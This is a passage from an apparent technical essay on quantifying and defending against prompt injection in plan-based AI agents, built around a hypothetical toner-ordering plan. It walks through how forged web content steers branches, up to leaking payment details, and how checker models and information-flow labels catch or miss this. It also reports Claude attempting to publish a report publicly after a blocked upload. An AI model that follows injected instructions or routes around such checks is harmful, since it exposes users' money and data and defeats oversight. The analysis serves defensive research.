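where |*C*| is the number of credentials, |*A*| is here the number of actions, and *α* and *β* are weights that the analyst chooses. This captures an attacker who gains access to new tools or passwords. In their tests, prompt injection raised the average unintended gain in privilege from 0.03 to 0.21. But an attacker who steers the toner plan into Branch 2 gains no new credentials or actions, because the plan already had permission to send the email. Measured this way, the leak of payment details involves no gain in privilege at all.

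Jamshidi and colleagues also use entropy to measure how evenly the risk is spread across interfaces. If *p*_i is interface *i*'s share of the total score, the entropy is −Σ *p*_i log *p*_i. It rose from 0.42 to 0.71 under prompt injection. Entropy helps decide whether to strengthen one interface or many, but a higher value doesn't mean more risk. Suppose a plan has two branches that each contribute 0.1 to the score. The total is 0.2 and the entropy, with natural logarithms, is 0.69. If one branch's contribution rises to 0.8, the total rises to 0.9, but the entropy falls to 0.35 because that branch now accounts for most of the total.

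In their best-known result, an attack compromised a multi-agent system with probability 0.24 when one agent was active, and 0.86 when seven were active and the controller carried out any action that at least one of them proposed. If seven agents each failed independently with probability 0.24, the chance that at least one failed would be 1 − 0.76^7 ≈ 0.85. The rule for combining proposals would therefore produce about the same increase by itself. Agents that share a model and read the same hostile text would tend to fail together, which would make the increase smaller.

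The formula that combines the agents' scores has a more basic flaw. It treats each score as a probability and calculates 1 − Π(1 − *A*^(m)) over the agents *m*. But *A* is a sum over interfaces and can exceed 1. Two agents with scores of 2 would get a combined score of 1 − (−1)(−1) = 0, the score of a system with no attack surface.

Jamshidi and colleagues' method of testing defences transfers better to plans. They ran the same attacks under the same settings with and without each defence. Their controls lowered the probability of compromise by 0.10, but also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 0.93 to 0.89 and raised the median delay from 420 to 468 milliseconds. Running a plan with and without one branch could likewise show how many attacks the branch makes possible and how many tasks succeed only because of it.

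### Counting the targets a defence removes

Research on control-flow integrity shows what can go wrong when a metric counts how much freedom an attacker has lost. A program contains many *indirect jumps*, whose destinations it works out as it runs, for instance when a function returns to the code that called it. Control-flow integrity limits where an attacker who has corrupted the program's memory can send such a jump. To measure how much this helps, Zhang and Sekar (2013), in *Control Flow Integrity for COTS Binaries*, introduced *average indirect target reduction* (AIR):

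AIR = (1/*n*) Σ_{j=1}^{n} (1 − |*T*_j|/*S*),

where *n* is the number of indirect jumps, |*T*_j| is the number of targets the defence permits for jump *j*, and *S* is the number possible without the defence.

Even with an AIR of 99%, a jump that could originally go to any of a million addresses can still go to 10,000, and an attacker may need only one.

Carlini, Barresi and colleagues (2015), in *Control-Flow Bending*, tested the strictest version of the defence that can be worked out in advance without breaking the program. This version permits a jump only if some legitimate run of the program could make it. Their attacks bent execution from one permitted path to another. For example, a large program calls the function `memcpy`, which copies data in memory, from many places. The attacker supplies arguments that make `memcpy` overwrite its own return address with the address of a different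 caller, and the defence allows the return because `memcpy` sometimes returns there legitimately. Powerful attacks were still possible in five of the six real programs they examined. They also showed that an attacker who controls the arguments of the standard function `printf` can use it to carry out any computation on the program's memory.

Adding a *shadow stack*, a protected record of which caller each function must return to, stopped attackers from running arbitrary code in three of the programs. The interpreter of a committed plan already keeps such a record, since it tracks which line comes next. An attacker can't make it finish one branch and continue in the middle of another, so this part of control-flow bending has no counterpart in plans.

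The attacks in *Data-Oriented Programming* (Hu, Shinde and colleagues, 2016) corrupt only ordinary data, so every jump in the program's control flow still goes to a legitimate target. They are built from short pieces of the program's own code that move, add or compare data. To chain these pieces, the attacker needs a loop that contains the memory flaw, so that each pass can run a different piece on data of the attacker's choosing. In nine programs, the researchers found 7,518 usable pieces and 5,052 loops that could drive them. Eight of the nine contained the pieces for arbitrary computation, and the researchers confirmed that two of them allowed it in practice. One of their three complete attacks turned a server into a bot that took commands over the network.

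Branch steering is more limited than these attacks because it can change only the values that the quarantined model returns, not arbitrary memory. But loops are a concern in plans too. If a plan goes through ten emails and chooses one of three actions for each, an attacker who wrote all ten can choose among 3^10 (about 59,000) sequences of permitted actions.

Target reduction is also of little use for judging the toner plan. Suppose the agent has 50 tools. Without a fixed plan, it could take any of 50 actions after reading a page. Each of the three tests in the toner plan leaves two ways to continue, a reduction of 1 − 2/50 = 96%. If the planner replaces the email in Branch 2 with a question to the user, the reduction is still 96%, because the test still leaves two ways to continue.

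### Influence measured in bits

Another approach measures how much an attacker's input can affect a result. *Measuring Channel Capacity to Distinguish Undue Influence* (Newsome, McCamant and Song, 2009) defines influence as log2 *N* bits, where *N* is the number of different values the attacker can produce.

Measuring in bits how much influence outside data have over a program can help separate false alarms from real attacks. Many security tools raise an alarm whenever outside data affect the destination of a jump. But a program may legitimately use outside data to choose among, say, eight routines, which is three bits of influence. An attacker who has taken over a 32-bit pointer may be able to set it to almost any of 2^32 values, which is nearly 32 bits. The measure correctly separated the two kinds of case in tests on network servers, including ones that the Blaster and SQL Slammer worms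 had attacked.

An attacker who controls Supplier A's page can choose among four paths through the toner plan: order from Supplier B, buy from Supplier A, send the email, or stop and ask the user. The attacker therefore has log2 4 = 2 bits of influence. One of the four paths leaks the user's payment details, yet 2 bits would look like a false alarm by the standard that Newsome and colleagues used, because choosing among a few of a program's ordinary routines is usually harmless.

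Measuring influence at the end of the plan avoids some double counting. The three branch conditions have two outcomes each, but the eight combinations produce only four different paths, because the plan never checks the price or the checkout if the toner is out of stock. The influence is therefore at most two bits, not three. The quarantined model can return thousands of different prices, but the plan only checks whether the price exceeds $200. In the average CaMeL-NOVA plan, about 24 branches depend on the quarantined model's output, so the influence over the path could range from 4.6 bits, if the branches are nested, to 24 bits, if they all rejoin.

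The contact address adds far more bits of influence than the choice of path. An address of 20 letters and digits can take 36^20 values, or about 103 bits. This high count correctly marks Branch 2 as unusual, since no other branch lets the page supply text for an action. But the attacker needs only one of those values, their own address. If the plan instead offered two addresses, one of them the attacker's, the influence would drop to one bit and the harm would be the same.

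### When equal influence means unequal danger

Lacombe and Bardin (2025), in *Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization*, give an example from ordinary software in which counting values fails completely. A program copies a message into a buffer of 256 bytes, and two different flaws let an attacker make it copy too much:

- If the message is shorter than its expected 40-byte header, a subtraction wraps around and the program tries to copy between 2^64 − 40 and 2^64 − 1 bytes. It always crashes.
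- If the message is too long, the program uses a leftover value that the attacker controls and copies between 257 and 296 bytes. The attacker can overwrite up to 40 bytes beyond the buffer and may be able to take over the program.

Each flaw allows 40 sizes, so the attacker has the same influence in both cases, about 5.3 bits, but only the second flaw is likely to be worth exploiting.

To tell them apart, Lacombe and Bardin give each possible value *n* a weight *ω*(*n*) for how dangerous it is. Their measure of *weighted quantitative control* is

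Σ_{n∈D} *ω*(*n*) / Σ_{n∈V} *ω*(*n*),

where *D* is the set of values the attacker can produce and *V* is the set of all values the variable could hold. For this example, they make the weight inversely proportional to the number of bytes copied beyond the buffer, because small overflows are more likely to hit something useful. The crash then scores almost 0 and the exploitable flaw 0.084. On real software, theirs was the only method they tested that could distinguish between certain flaws in U-Boot, a program that starts up embedded devices.

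The weights again come from expert judgement, but they apply to outcomes instead of entry points, and a plan's branches differ in their outcomes. If *V* contains only the plan's own paths and the attacker can select all of them, the measure equals 1 whatever the paths do. Comparing two plans would require using the same *V* for both, such as everything the agent's tools could do without a plan.

### Contamination and suppression

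A forged stock notice brings false information into the plan and also hides whether the toner is really in stock. Clarkson and Schneider, in *Quantification of Integrity*, measure the two effects separately. *Contamination* is the amount of untrusted information that reaches a trusted output. *Suppression* is the amount of information about the correct output that gets lost. Both use *mutual information*, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If *U*_in is the untrusted input, *T*_in the trusted input and *T*_out the trusted output, the expected contamination is

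*C* = *I*(*U*_in, *T*_out | *T*_in).

If a program outputs the correct answer with the attacker's text next to it, the output shows contamination but no suppression, because the correct answer is still there. The output shows both contamination and suppression if the program scrambles the correct answer with the attacker's text.

Suppose Supplier A has toner half the time, and an attacker's notice always makes the quarantined model answer "no". The answer then reveals nothing about the real stock, so one bit is suppressed. The contamination is zero, because an input that never varies carries no information. Measuring only contamination would therefore miss an attack that sends every order to Supplier B. Newsome and colleagues avoid this problem by counting the answers the attacker could cause, which gives one bit whether or not the attacker varies the notice.

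Measuring suppression can also miss an attack. If an attacker reversed every stock notice, the answer would be wrong every time, but anyone who knew about the reversal could still recover the truth from it. Clarkson and Schneider's basic measure of suppression would therefore be zero, even though the interpreter, which doesn't undo the reversal, would take the wrong branch on every run.

These measures also require probabilities for the inputs. *Calculating Quantitative Integrity and Security for Imperative Programs*, by Chothia, Novakovic and Singh, presents a framework that calculates these measures for programs in a small language. A committed plan is roughly that kind of program, but someone would first have to estimate how often the quarantined model gives each answer, with and without an attack.

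### Three versions of the toner plan

The table shows the simplest form of each measure for the original plan, a version that asks the user for help instead of sending the email, and a version that keeps the email but drops the price limit. Every entry and exit point counts as 1, and the agent has 50 tools.

| | Original plan | Asks the user instead of emailing | No price limit |
|---|---|---|---|
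| Entry and exit points | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Average target reduction | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| Influence over the path | 2 bits | 2 bits | 1.6 bits |
| Influence over the path and the address | about 103 bits | 2 bits | about 103 bits |
| Can payment details leak? | Yes | No | Yes |
| When can the user pay over $200 at Supplier A? | If the price answer is false | If the price answer is false | Whenever the price is higher |

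The number of entry and exit points shows how many answers and actions a reviewer has to check, but it improves with both changes, even though dropping the price limit makes the plan worse. Target reduction shows that the plan rules out most actions, but neither change affects it. The version without a price limit ranks as the safest of the three on influence over the path.

Only the measure that includes the address singles out the version that can't leak payment details. It does so because the address is free text, not because the email contains anything sensitive. A plan that let Supplier A's page fill in a 20-character delivery note would score about the same. To rank the three versions correctly, a measure would have to account for what the user could lose on each path the attacker can select.

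## What one more branch adds to the worst case

Foerster and colleagues state that the attack surface grows as plans become more complex. A larger attack surface hurts the user only if it lets an attacker do something worse or succeed more often, and an extra branch doesn't always allow either.

Let *S* be the set of action sequences that an attacker can select in a plan, including any values the attacker supplies, and let *H*(*s*) be the user's loss if the agent carries out sequence *s*. The worst case is

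*W*(*S*) = max_{s∈S} *H*(*s*).

Suppose the planner adds a branch that makes a further set of sequences, *N*, selectable. If all the old sequences remain selectable, the new worst case is

*W*(*S* ∪ *N*) = max(*W*(*S*), *W*(*N*)).

Adding a branch never lowers the worst case, and raises it only if the new branch lets an attacker cause a greater loss than was already possible. The number of branches has no effect by itself. Suppose a plan has ten branches, only one of which can run in a given execution, and each can cost the user $20. An eleventh $20 branch leaves the worst case at $20, while one that can cost $200 raises it to $200.

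An attacker can usually still select the old sequences, even though a new branch takes over some observations that used to lead elsewhere. In the toner plan, Branch 2 sends the email if the quarantined model answers that the order didn't go through, where the plan would otherwise have ended. An attacker who prefers the old ending can still get it by making the quarantined model answer "yes". If the attacker can't produce the observation that avoids the new branch, the formula no longer applies, and adding the branch can make the plan safer.

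### Branches that raise the worst case and branches that lower it

Some branches give the agent no new powers. Suppose the planner adds a branch that checks Supplier A's catalogue when the product page doesn't make clear whether the toner is in stock, and then continues to the same checkout under the same $200 limit. Every new path ends in an order that the attacker could already cause, so the worst case stays the same. But the attack may succeed more often, because the attacker can now place a false notice on a second page.

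A branch with a new destination or an irreversible action is more dangerous. Branch 2 is an example, since nothing else in the toner plan sends payment details to an address taken from a web page. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a similar fallback from inside the company. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and an automated check blocked the attempt. Claude came up with this fallback at run time, but a planner could write the same one in advance. Both steps upload a report, so a reviewer who looked only at the type of action would miss that the fallback makes the report public.

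A branch can also remove harmful paths. Suppose the interpreter compares the amount in the outgoing payment request with $200 and stops the plan if the amount is higher. An attacker can display any price on the page, but the check uses the amount in the request itself, so all paths on which the user pays more than $200 drop out of *S*. The attacker can now make the plan stop, which delays the user. If a delay is less harmful than the removed paths, the extra branch improves the worst case, or leaves it unchanged if some remaining path is at least as harmful as those removed.

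The same comparison protects much less if the attacker can forge the number. Zingrillo and colleagues point out that a checkout request may list item numbers but no total. The price then has to come from the screen, where an advertisement or a customer review can imitate the shop's own price. An attacker who displays $180 gets a $400 order past the check, so the check removes no path from *S*. It still catches accidental misreadings, and the attacker has to fake one more thing. If it catches half of all forgeries, an attacker needs two attempts on average instead of one, but the worst case is the same as without the check.

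### Accidents and deliberate choices

An accidental misreading and one caused by an attacker can send the agent into the same branch, but the attacker can choose which branch. If accidental misreadings lead to branch *i* with probability *p*_i, and the loss there is *L*_i, the average loss is Σ *p*_i*L*_i. An attacker who can select any branch can cause a loss of max *L*_i.

Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, compare designing for a hostile opponent to programming a machine that gives maliciously wrong answers at the worst moment. Schneier, in his foreword to Ross Anderson's *Security Engineering*, adds that such an opponent makes things fail repeatedly, whereas reliable software has to withstand random errors.

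In the toner plan, the mean loss and the worst case can be far apart. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that accidental misreadings lead to Branch 1 in 60% of cases, with a loss of $20, to Branch 2 in 30%, with a loss of $200, and to Branch 3 in 10%, with no loss. The mean loss per misreading is 0.6 × $20 + 0.3 × $200 + 0.1 × $0 = $72, while the worst case is $200. The table compares three ways of reducing these losses.

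| Version of the plan | Mean loss per accidental misreading | Worst loss an attacker can choose | Recovery after a failed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | $72 | $200 | Yes |
| More accurate reader: only 3% of misreadings lead to Branch 2, and the other 27% go to Branch 3 | $18 | $200 | Yes |
| Branch 2 may write only to an address on file, with the loss capped at $20 | $18 | $20 | Yes |
| No Branch 2 | About $17 | $20 | No |

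The more accurate reader and the cap reduce the mean by the same amount, but only the cap helps against an attacker, who can deliberately cause mistakes that rarely happen by accident.

Deleting Branch 2 limits an attacker no more than capping it does, because the attacker can still cause a $20 loss through Branch 1. Deleting it does slightly better against accidents. The $17 figure assumes that the remaining misreadings divide between Branches 1 and 3 in the same proportion as before. If the misreadings that used to lead to Branch 2 did no harm, the mean would be $12. Keeping the capped branch therefore costs between $1 and $6 per misreading.

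Whether the recovery is worth that much depends on how often the user needs it. Suppose one run in 100 has an accidental misreading, the checkout really fails in two runs in 100, and completing the order after a real failure is worth $10 to the user. On average, the capped branch costs at most 6 cents per run and gains 20 cents. The uncapped branch costs up to 60 cents per run for the same gain, so it isn't worth keeping even if nobody attacks.

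Which branch to fix first also depends on whether the concern is accidents or attacks. In *Nature plays with dice*, Golany, Kaplan and colleagues (2009) worked out how to divide a limited budget among sites that need protection. The best policy against chance concentrates spending where it has the greatest effect, while the best policy against a terrorist spreads spending to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites.

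Suppose the developer of the toner plan has time to reduce the loss on one branch by $20. Against accidents, Branch 1 is the better choice because misreadings lead there twice as often. Improving it lowers the mean loss from $72 to $60, compared with $66 for improving Branch 2. But it leaves the worst case at $200, whereas improving Branch 2 lowers that to $180. A developer who sets priorities by counting errors on ordinary websites would therefore start with the wrong branch for defending against an attacker. If further work reduced the loss on Branch 2 to $20, the developer would have to improve both branches to lower the worst case further.

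The example probably understates the difference between accidents and attacks, because it assigns each branch the same loss in both cases. If the model mistakenly reports that an order failed on an honest page, it will probably still find the supplier's real contact address and send the payment details to a shop the user already meant to pay, whereas an attacker would supply a different address. But attackers seek their own gain rather than the user's greatest loss, so someone who earns a commission at Supplier B would choose Branch 1. The maximum is therefore an upper limit on the loss an attacker can cause, and the actual loss may be smaller.

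### Harmless steps that combine

The worst-case formula applies to whole sequences of actions, so a planner can't show that a branch is safe by checking its actions one at a time. Suppose one branch looks up the user's past orders to find out which cartridge fits the printer, and another posts a question on Supplier A's public forum if the product page is unclear. The lookup reveals nothing to outsiders, and a question about toner is harmless by itself. But if the plan builds the question from everything the agent has found so far, an attacker who triggers both branches can make the agent publish the user's order history.

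Anderson and Needham describe a real fallback with a flaw of this kind. A large British bank wanted its cash machines to pay out limited sums while its mainframes were busy overnight. It stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card so that a machine could check it without contacting the bank, but nothing linked the PIN to the account number. A criminal with the right equipment put someone else's account number on his own card and withdrew that person's money with his own PIN. The bank eventually switched to fully online processing, in effect deleting the branch.

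The number of combinations grows faster than the number of branches. In a plan with 24 branches that can all run in the same task, there are 276 pairs. A 25th branch adds 24 more pairs, and larger combinations too. CaMeL-NOVA plans average about 24 branches that depend on model output, although some of these exclude one another. Most pairs are harmless, and a reviewer can narrow the search by looking for branches that read private data and branches that send data out. But a branch adds no new powers only if that holds for every path that runs through it.

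Loops create a similar problem because the $20 cap in the example holds only if Branch 2 runs once. If the plan processes ten orders and an attacker can trigger the branch for each, the total loss can reach $200. The planner would have to cap the loss for the whole run, not just for each pass.

A fallback can also repeat an action. If the first route times out after placing an order, the fallback may place it again. Zingrillo and colleagues acknowledge this risk for plans that call an MCP tool first and fall back on clicking through the website, as their merged plans typically do, but they did not test for it. Both routes have the same powers, so a reviewer who compared only their permissions would conclude that the fallback adds nothing to the worst case.

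### Plans too long to review

Someone can read a committed plan before it runs, which is one of its advantages. But this protects the user only if the reader finds the dangerous path, which is harder in a longer plan.

In *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli had 50 people, 46 of them professional developers, look for errors in three changes to a text editor's code. One change was 31 lines, and the other two were 233 and 490. The reviewers found a significantly larger share of the errors in the short change. For comparison, CaMeL-NOVA plans average 213 lines, and the toner plan has about 15.

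The experiment didn't separate length from complexity. All the participants reviewed the short change first, so tiredness may explain part of the difference. Like most users who look at a plan, they didn't know the code, but most users aren't programmers and would probably do worse.

Baum and colleagues also examined errors that a reviewer can find only, or much more easily, by combining information from different parts of the code. Reviewers with greater working memory capacity tended to find more of these errors, but capacity had almost no association with finding other errors. Two branches that are dangerous only in combination are an error of this kind. Adding branches creates more pairs to check and puts the two branches in each pair further apart.

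Even a very short program can hide a serious flaw. Anderson and Needham recount that in 1982 Denning and Sacco published a three-message protocol for agreeing on an encryption key. No one noticed until 1994, when Abadi did, that the recipient could use the protocol to impersonate the sender to someone else. Keeping a plan short makes it easier to review but doesn't guarantee that the reviewer will find the worst path.

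To remove harmful paths, a planner might instead have the agent ask the user whenever a branch looks risky. An attacker can't forge the user's answer, but the user may approve without reading. Anthropic commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers received a request to approve a clearly dangerous command during a coding task. Only 143 (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the figures in support of replacing such requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

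The decline within a session matters for branching plans because each branch that asks for permission makes the user less attentive to the next request. An attacker who can trigger several harmless requests first may have a better chance of getting a harmful one approved. In ordinary use of Claude Code, users rejected 39% of proposed plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people examine plans more critically than single steps, though many rejections may have had nothing to do with safety.

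Software can also review a plan. In COBRA, the planner writes the limits for each branch. Zingrillo and colleagues checked these limits by hand in 30 benchmark cases. The limits were correct in 28 cases, too strict in one and too permissive in one. If each branch had an independent 1-in-30 chance of receiving a limit that is too permissive, a plan with four branches would contain at least one such limit 13% of the time, and a plan with 40 branches 74% of the time. The true rate per branch is probably lower, since one case can involve several branches. One error in 30 cases also gives only a very rough estimate. But a branch that should add no new powers can still raise the worst case by mistake, and more branches make such a mistake more likely, even though the number of branches doesn't appear in the formula.

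### Routines that many plans share

An attacker has to anticipate a branch to exploit it, so in practice *S* is smaller than the full set of paths in the plan, and a predictable branch adds more to it than an obscure one. The routines that make plans more reliable also make them more predictable. Foerster and colleagues found that plans for the same task had an average cosine similarity in tool use of 0.35 with the unoptimized version of CaMeL and 0.84 with CaMeL-NOVA, whose system prompt describes common routines.

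A shared routine can also let an attacker select other branches. Clicking a fake cookie notice, for example, can take the agent to a page that the attacker controls entirely, even though dismissing a notice seems to add no new powers. When assessing a branch's powers, a planner should therefore count any control it gives an attacker over what the agent sees later, as well as the branch's own actions.

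Routines shared across users' plans also increase the total harm. An attacker has little reason to target a fallback that appears in only one user's plan, but a forged notice that works on a routine in thousands of plans can be profitable even if each victim loses only $20. The worst case for a single user doesn't reflect this, so a company that runs agents for many people would also need to estimate how many of them one attack could reach.

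### What experiments have varied

No published experiment appears to have varied the number of branches in a committed plan while keeping its permissions fixed. The closest measurement is in *AgentDyn* (2026), which groups GPT-4o's results under attack by the number of steps in the task. The share of tasks completed fell from 100% for two steps to 23.6% for more than ten. The attack success rate peaked at around six steps, possibly because longer tasks give an attacker more opportunities but the agent often fails before it reaches them. The tasks also differed in content, and the results don't separate the effect of branches from that of length.

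Zingrillo and colleagues held the request and the models fixed and varied the protections instead. None of the 199 attacks in STEER-Bench succeeded against the complete system, but 174 succeeded when the team switched off the protection each attack was meant to test. This is good evidence that limits on actions matter, but it doesn't show what effect extra branches have under the same limits.

Zingrillo and colleagues report that merging five plans into one helps the agent complete more tasks on the first attempt, but they give no attack success rate for the merged plans. A convenient test would be to run the same attacks on the five original plans and on the merged one, with the same permissions, and record how often the attacks succeed and how much the user loses. If merging only adds alternatives, the worst loss in the merged plan should equal the worst among the five, even if attacks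 succeed more often. A greater loss would mean that steps from different plans had become harmful in combination.

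## Checking the condition that selects a branch

An attacker who cannot cause a real failure must falsify an answer from the quarantined model to steer the agent into a branch. A defence can check that answer against other evidence. It can also limit what the plan may do in response to any answer that an outsider could have influenced.

### Second opinions

Engineers of fault-tolerant computers have long run several independent programs on the same problem and treated disagreement between them as a sign of a fault. Foerster and colleagues applied this idea to CaMeL-NOVA. They treat every function that calls the quarantined model as potentially faulty and have another model check the function's output before the plan uses it. If the checker flags a possible attack, the interpreter halts and returns a record of the run to the user.

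The first check, *DOM Consistency*, uses the Document Object Model (DOM), the browser's structured list of a page's elements. In the DOM, a static Google banner sits inside a frame marked "Advertisement". The checking model receives the DOM, the planner's instruction and the position that the quarantined model returned. If the instruction was to accept cookies and the position is inside an advertisement, the checking model should raise an alarm. The second check, *Multi-Modal Consensus*, adds an independent model that compares the quarantined model's output with the screenshot. In these tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 did the first check and GPT-5 did the second.

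| | DOM Consistency | Multi-Modal Consensus |
|---|---|---|
| Fake cookie notice used in the test | Static banner | HTML5 banner |
| Attacks caught | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Harmless tasks with a false alarm | 4 of 17 | 3 of 17 |
| – in Chrome | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| – in other applications | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Model costs for 17 tasks ($5.40 with no check) | $11.57 | $18.37 |

Ten attacks are too few to measure a detection rate. At 95% confidence, 6 out of 10 is consistent with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. Some attacks may also have failed because of how the plan searched for the notice, and the counts don't separate these failures from alarms.

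The results don't show which check is better, because each was tested against a different attack. A static banner leaves the "Advertisement" frame in place, where the DOM checker can find it. In an HTML5 banner, the attacker's code replaces that frame with one for a cookie notice, which gets past the DOM check. Foerster and colleagues therefore used the HTML5 banner to test the stronger defence.

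The false alarm counts cover up to five attempts per task, so the rate for a single attempt is lower. On the first attempt at the eight Chrome tasks, the DOM check raised no false alarms and the consensus check raised two. In every false alarm in Chrome, a checker mistook a real cookie notice for a fake. The one false alarm elsewhere came from a spreadsheet cell that looked like a malicious overlay. Both checkers were told to look for attacks in advertisement banners, which helps explain why they rarely interfered outside the browser. With broader instructions they might catch other attacks, but they would also stop more harmless tasks.

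A more suspicious checker catches more forged notices but also rejects more real ones. This trade-off is hard to avoid because a good forgery looks like a real notice. Suppose one task in 1,000 encounters a forged notice, and a checker catches half of the forgeries but raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless tasks. In 10,000 tasks, it would catch 5 attacks and halt about 500 harmless tasks. A user who gets a hundred false alarms for every real one will probably start to ignore all of them.

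A second model also helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. It often does with images optimized to deceive the first, but a forged notice imitates something familiar, so it may well fool both. Foerster and colleagues' noise-like banner also got past the checks, even at a setting that allowed many false alarms, because the link it made the model choose was genuine.

### Labels that follow the data

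*Information-flow control* doesn't require anyone to judge whether an answer is true. It restricts how an agent may use the answer according to where it came from. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe how this works for agents:

1. Software labels each value when it enters the system. The user's request is trusted, and text from a public web page is untrusted.
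2. A value computed from several others is untrusted if any of them is. The quarantined model can't remove the label, so its answer about an untrusted page is untrusted too.
3. Before a tool call with real consequences, the software compares the labels with a policy. For example, a policy might require a trusted recipient for an email but allow untrusted text in the body.

A separate label records who may read each value. If only the user and Supplier A may read the payment details, a policy can block any message that sends the details to anyone else.

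These rules stop the leak in Branch 2 of the toner plan, because the contact address comes from a web page. They don't stop a forged stock notice from triggering Branch 1. The planner wrote both arguments of `order("toner", SUPPLIER_B)`, so both are trusted, even though the page determined whether the agent placed the order.

### Implicit flows

An *implicit flow* occurs when data influence an action without becoming part of it. In an example from *Ghost in the Agent* (2026), an agent runs a tool if an email contains the word "urgent". Nothing from the email goes into the tool call, so software that only tracks copied data would not detect the email's influence.

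Girrens and Wang track implicit flows in SPA with one more label, *pc*. The letters stand for "program counter", the part of a processor that records which instruction comes next. The label describes whether untrusted data could have influenced the plan's arrival at its current step, and it starts out as the label of the user's request. At a condition *p*, the checker updates it to

*pc*′ = *pc* ⊔ λ(*p*),

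where λ(*p*) is the label of the values in the condition, and the result of ⊔ is untrusted if either side is. A step inside the branch with arguments *x*_1 to *x*_n then has the label

*pc*′ ⊔ λ(*x*_1) ⊔ … ⊔ λ(*x*_n).

An untrusted condition makes every action that depends on it untrusted, even if the planner wrote all the arguments. The rule covers both branches because SPA checks the plan before it runs, when the interpreter could still take either one.

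In the toner plan, the answer about stock comes from Supplier A's page, so *pc* becomes untrusted at the first test. It stays untrusted through the tests on the price and the order's outcome, which lead to Branch 2. The email would be untrusted even if the planner had written Supplier A's real address into the plan.

The same reasoning applies to the actions the user wants:

| Action | Label from arguments alone | Label with branch conditions included |
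|---|---|---|
| Order at Supplier B (Branch 1) | Trusted | Untrusted |
| Checkout at Supplier A (main path) | Trusted | Untrusted |
| Email with payment details (Branch 2) | Untrusted | Untrusted |

If orders and emails both require a trusted label, this plan can only stop and ask the user. SPA would not start the plan, because SPA rejects a plan if any tool call in any branch breaks a policy. An extra fallback can therefore make SPA refuse a plan whose main path is acceptable. A system that checks each call at run time would stop only when it reached a forbidden call.

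The label on a condition can end where the branches rejoin, because the next step runs no matter which branch was taken. *Type-Directed, Secure-by-Construction Enclave Partitioning for LLVM* (2026), a paper on compiler security, resets the label at that point. A branch that dismisses a cookie notice would then not affect later steps, provided it changes nothing they use. But a click on a fake notice can load a different page, so an agent that uses a browser would also need a label for the browser's current state.

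### CaMeL's two modes and FIDES

CaMeL gives each value tags, called *capabilities*, that record where the value came from and who may read it. Its security policies are short Python functions that examine these tags. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) explains that the interpreter follows the data while the plan runs.

In CaMeL's normal mode, a value inherits tags only from the values used to compute it. In strict mode, it also inherits the tags of any condition that determined whether the line that computed it ran. The table shows the resulting labels for the toner plan, with normal mode in the middle column and strict mode in the right-hand column. A policy that requires trusted arguments would therefore allow the order at Supplier B in normal mode and block it in strict mode.

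The protection also depends on the policies. Girrens and Wang note that CaMeL's policies can make finer distinctions than a simple ranking of labels, but someone has to write a correct and complete policy for each tool. According to Foerster and colleagues, most users lack the expertise to do this, and no method exists for deriving the policies automatically.

Costa and colleagues' system, FIDES, calls its planner again before every action. Like the controller in Willison's proposal, it shows the planner only the names of variables that hold untrusted results. The planner may open a variable, but every action it chooses afterwards is then untrusted, as it would be after a branch on an untrusted condition whose label never resets.

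Costa and colleagues chose not to protect fully against implicit flows. They argue that, for secrets, full protection would effectively forbid the agent from taking almost any publicly visible action after reading something confidential. FIDES instead guarantees *explicit secrecy*, which prevents confidential data from flowing directly to places where it doesn't belong. Someone who can watch the sequence of tool calls may still infer a little about the data that influenced it.

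### Accepting a narrow answer as trusted

*Endorsement* means deliberately accepting an untrusted value as trusted. In FIDES, labels can also record how much information a value can carry, with yes/no answers at the bottom, choices from a fixed list above them, and free text at the top. A policy may then accept an untrusted yes/no answer because it gives an attacker at most one bit of influence.

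Suppose a user asks the agent to check three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. The quarantined model returns yes or no, and the planner receives only that answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the details into a variable, and the planner passes the variable to the calendar without reading its contents.

Endorsing yes/no answers would work well for the toner plan if the planner also rephrased the price question as "Is the price at most $200?" Both orders could go ahead, while the free-text address would still block the email. But this depends on what Branch 2 contains. If Branch 2 cancelled the user's other orders at Supplier A after a failed checkout, it would need no text from the page, so one endorsed "no" would be enough to trigger the cancellations.

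Costa and colleagues justify the exception by arguing that a yes/no answer is unlikely to carry a prompt injection. That is a good reason to let a planner see one. But *Trident* (2026), which presents a newer agent design, acknowledges that the yes/no format doesn't limit the harm.

Girrens and Wang suggest restricting endorsement to particular uses and requiring an explicit check first. In the system *APPA* (2026) describes, the agent can read untrusted material in a separate copy of its conversation and return a value in a format fixed beforehand. Even if the format is right, the value stays untrusted unless the people who deploy the system have explicitly decided to promote it to trusted.

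### Lost tasks

Without endorsement, labels tend to spread until they block useful work. *Trident* calls this *label creep* and explains why it is worse for agents that replan. In a program, a condition's influence ends where its branches rejoin, but an agent that chooses each action based on everything it has read has no such point.

Experiments on AgentDojo show how much work the checks can block. The table gives the share of tasks completed when nobody is attacking.

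| System and tasks | Model | Without label checks | With label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, workspace | GPT-4o | 75.0% | 37.0% |
| FIDES, workspace | GPT-4o | 63.5% | 59.0% |
| Ordinary agent, banking | GPT-4o | 98.8% | 37.5% |
| FIDES, banking | GPT-4o | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| SPA, all tasks | GPT-5.4 nano | 53.0% | 29.0% |

When untrusted data is hidden from the planner, the checks block far fewer tasks, although some tasks become harder. Costa and colleagues attribute many of the remaining failures in banking to tasks that tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, the kind of influence the policy is meant to prevent. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, used the hidden variables better and raised FIDES's score on travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

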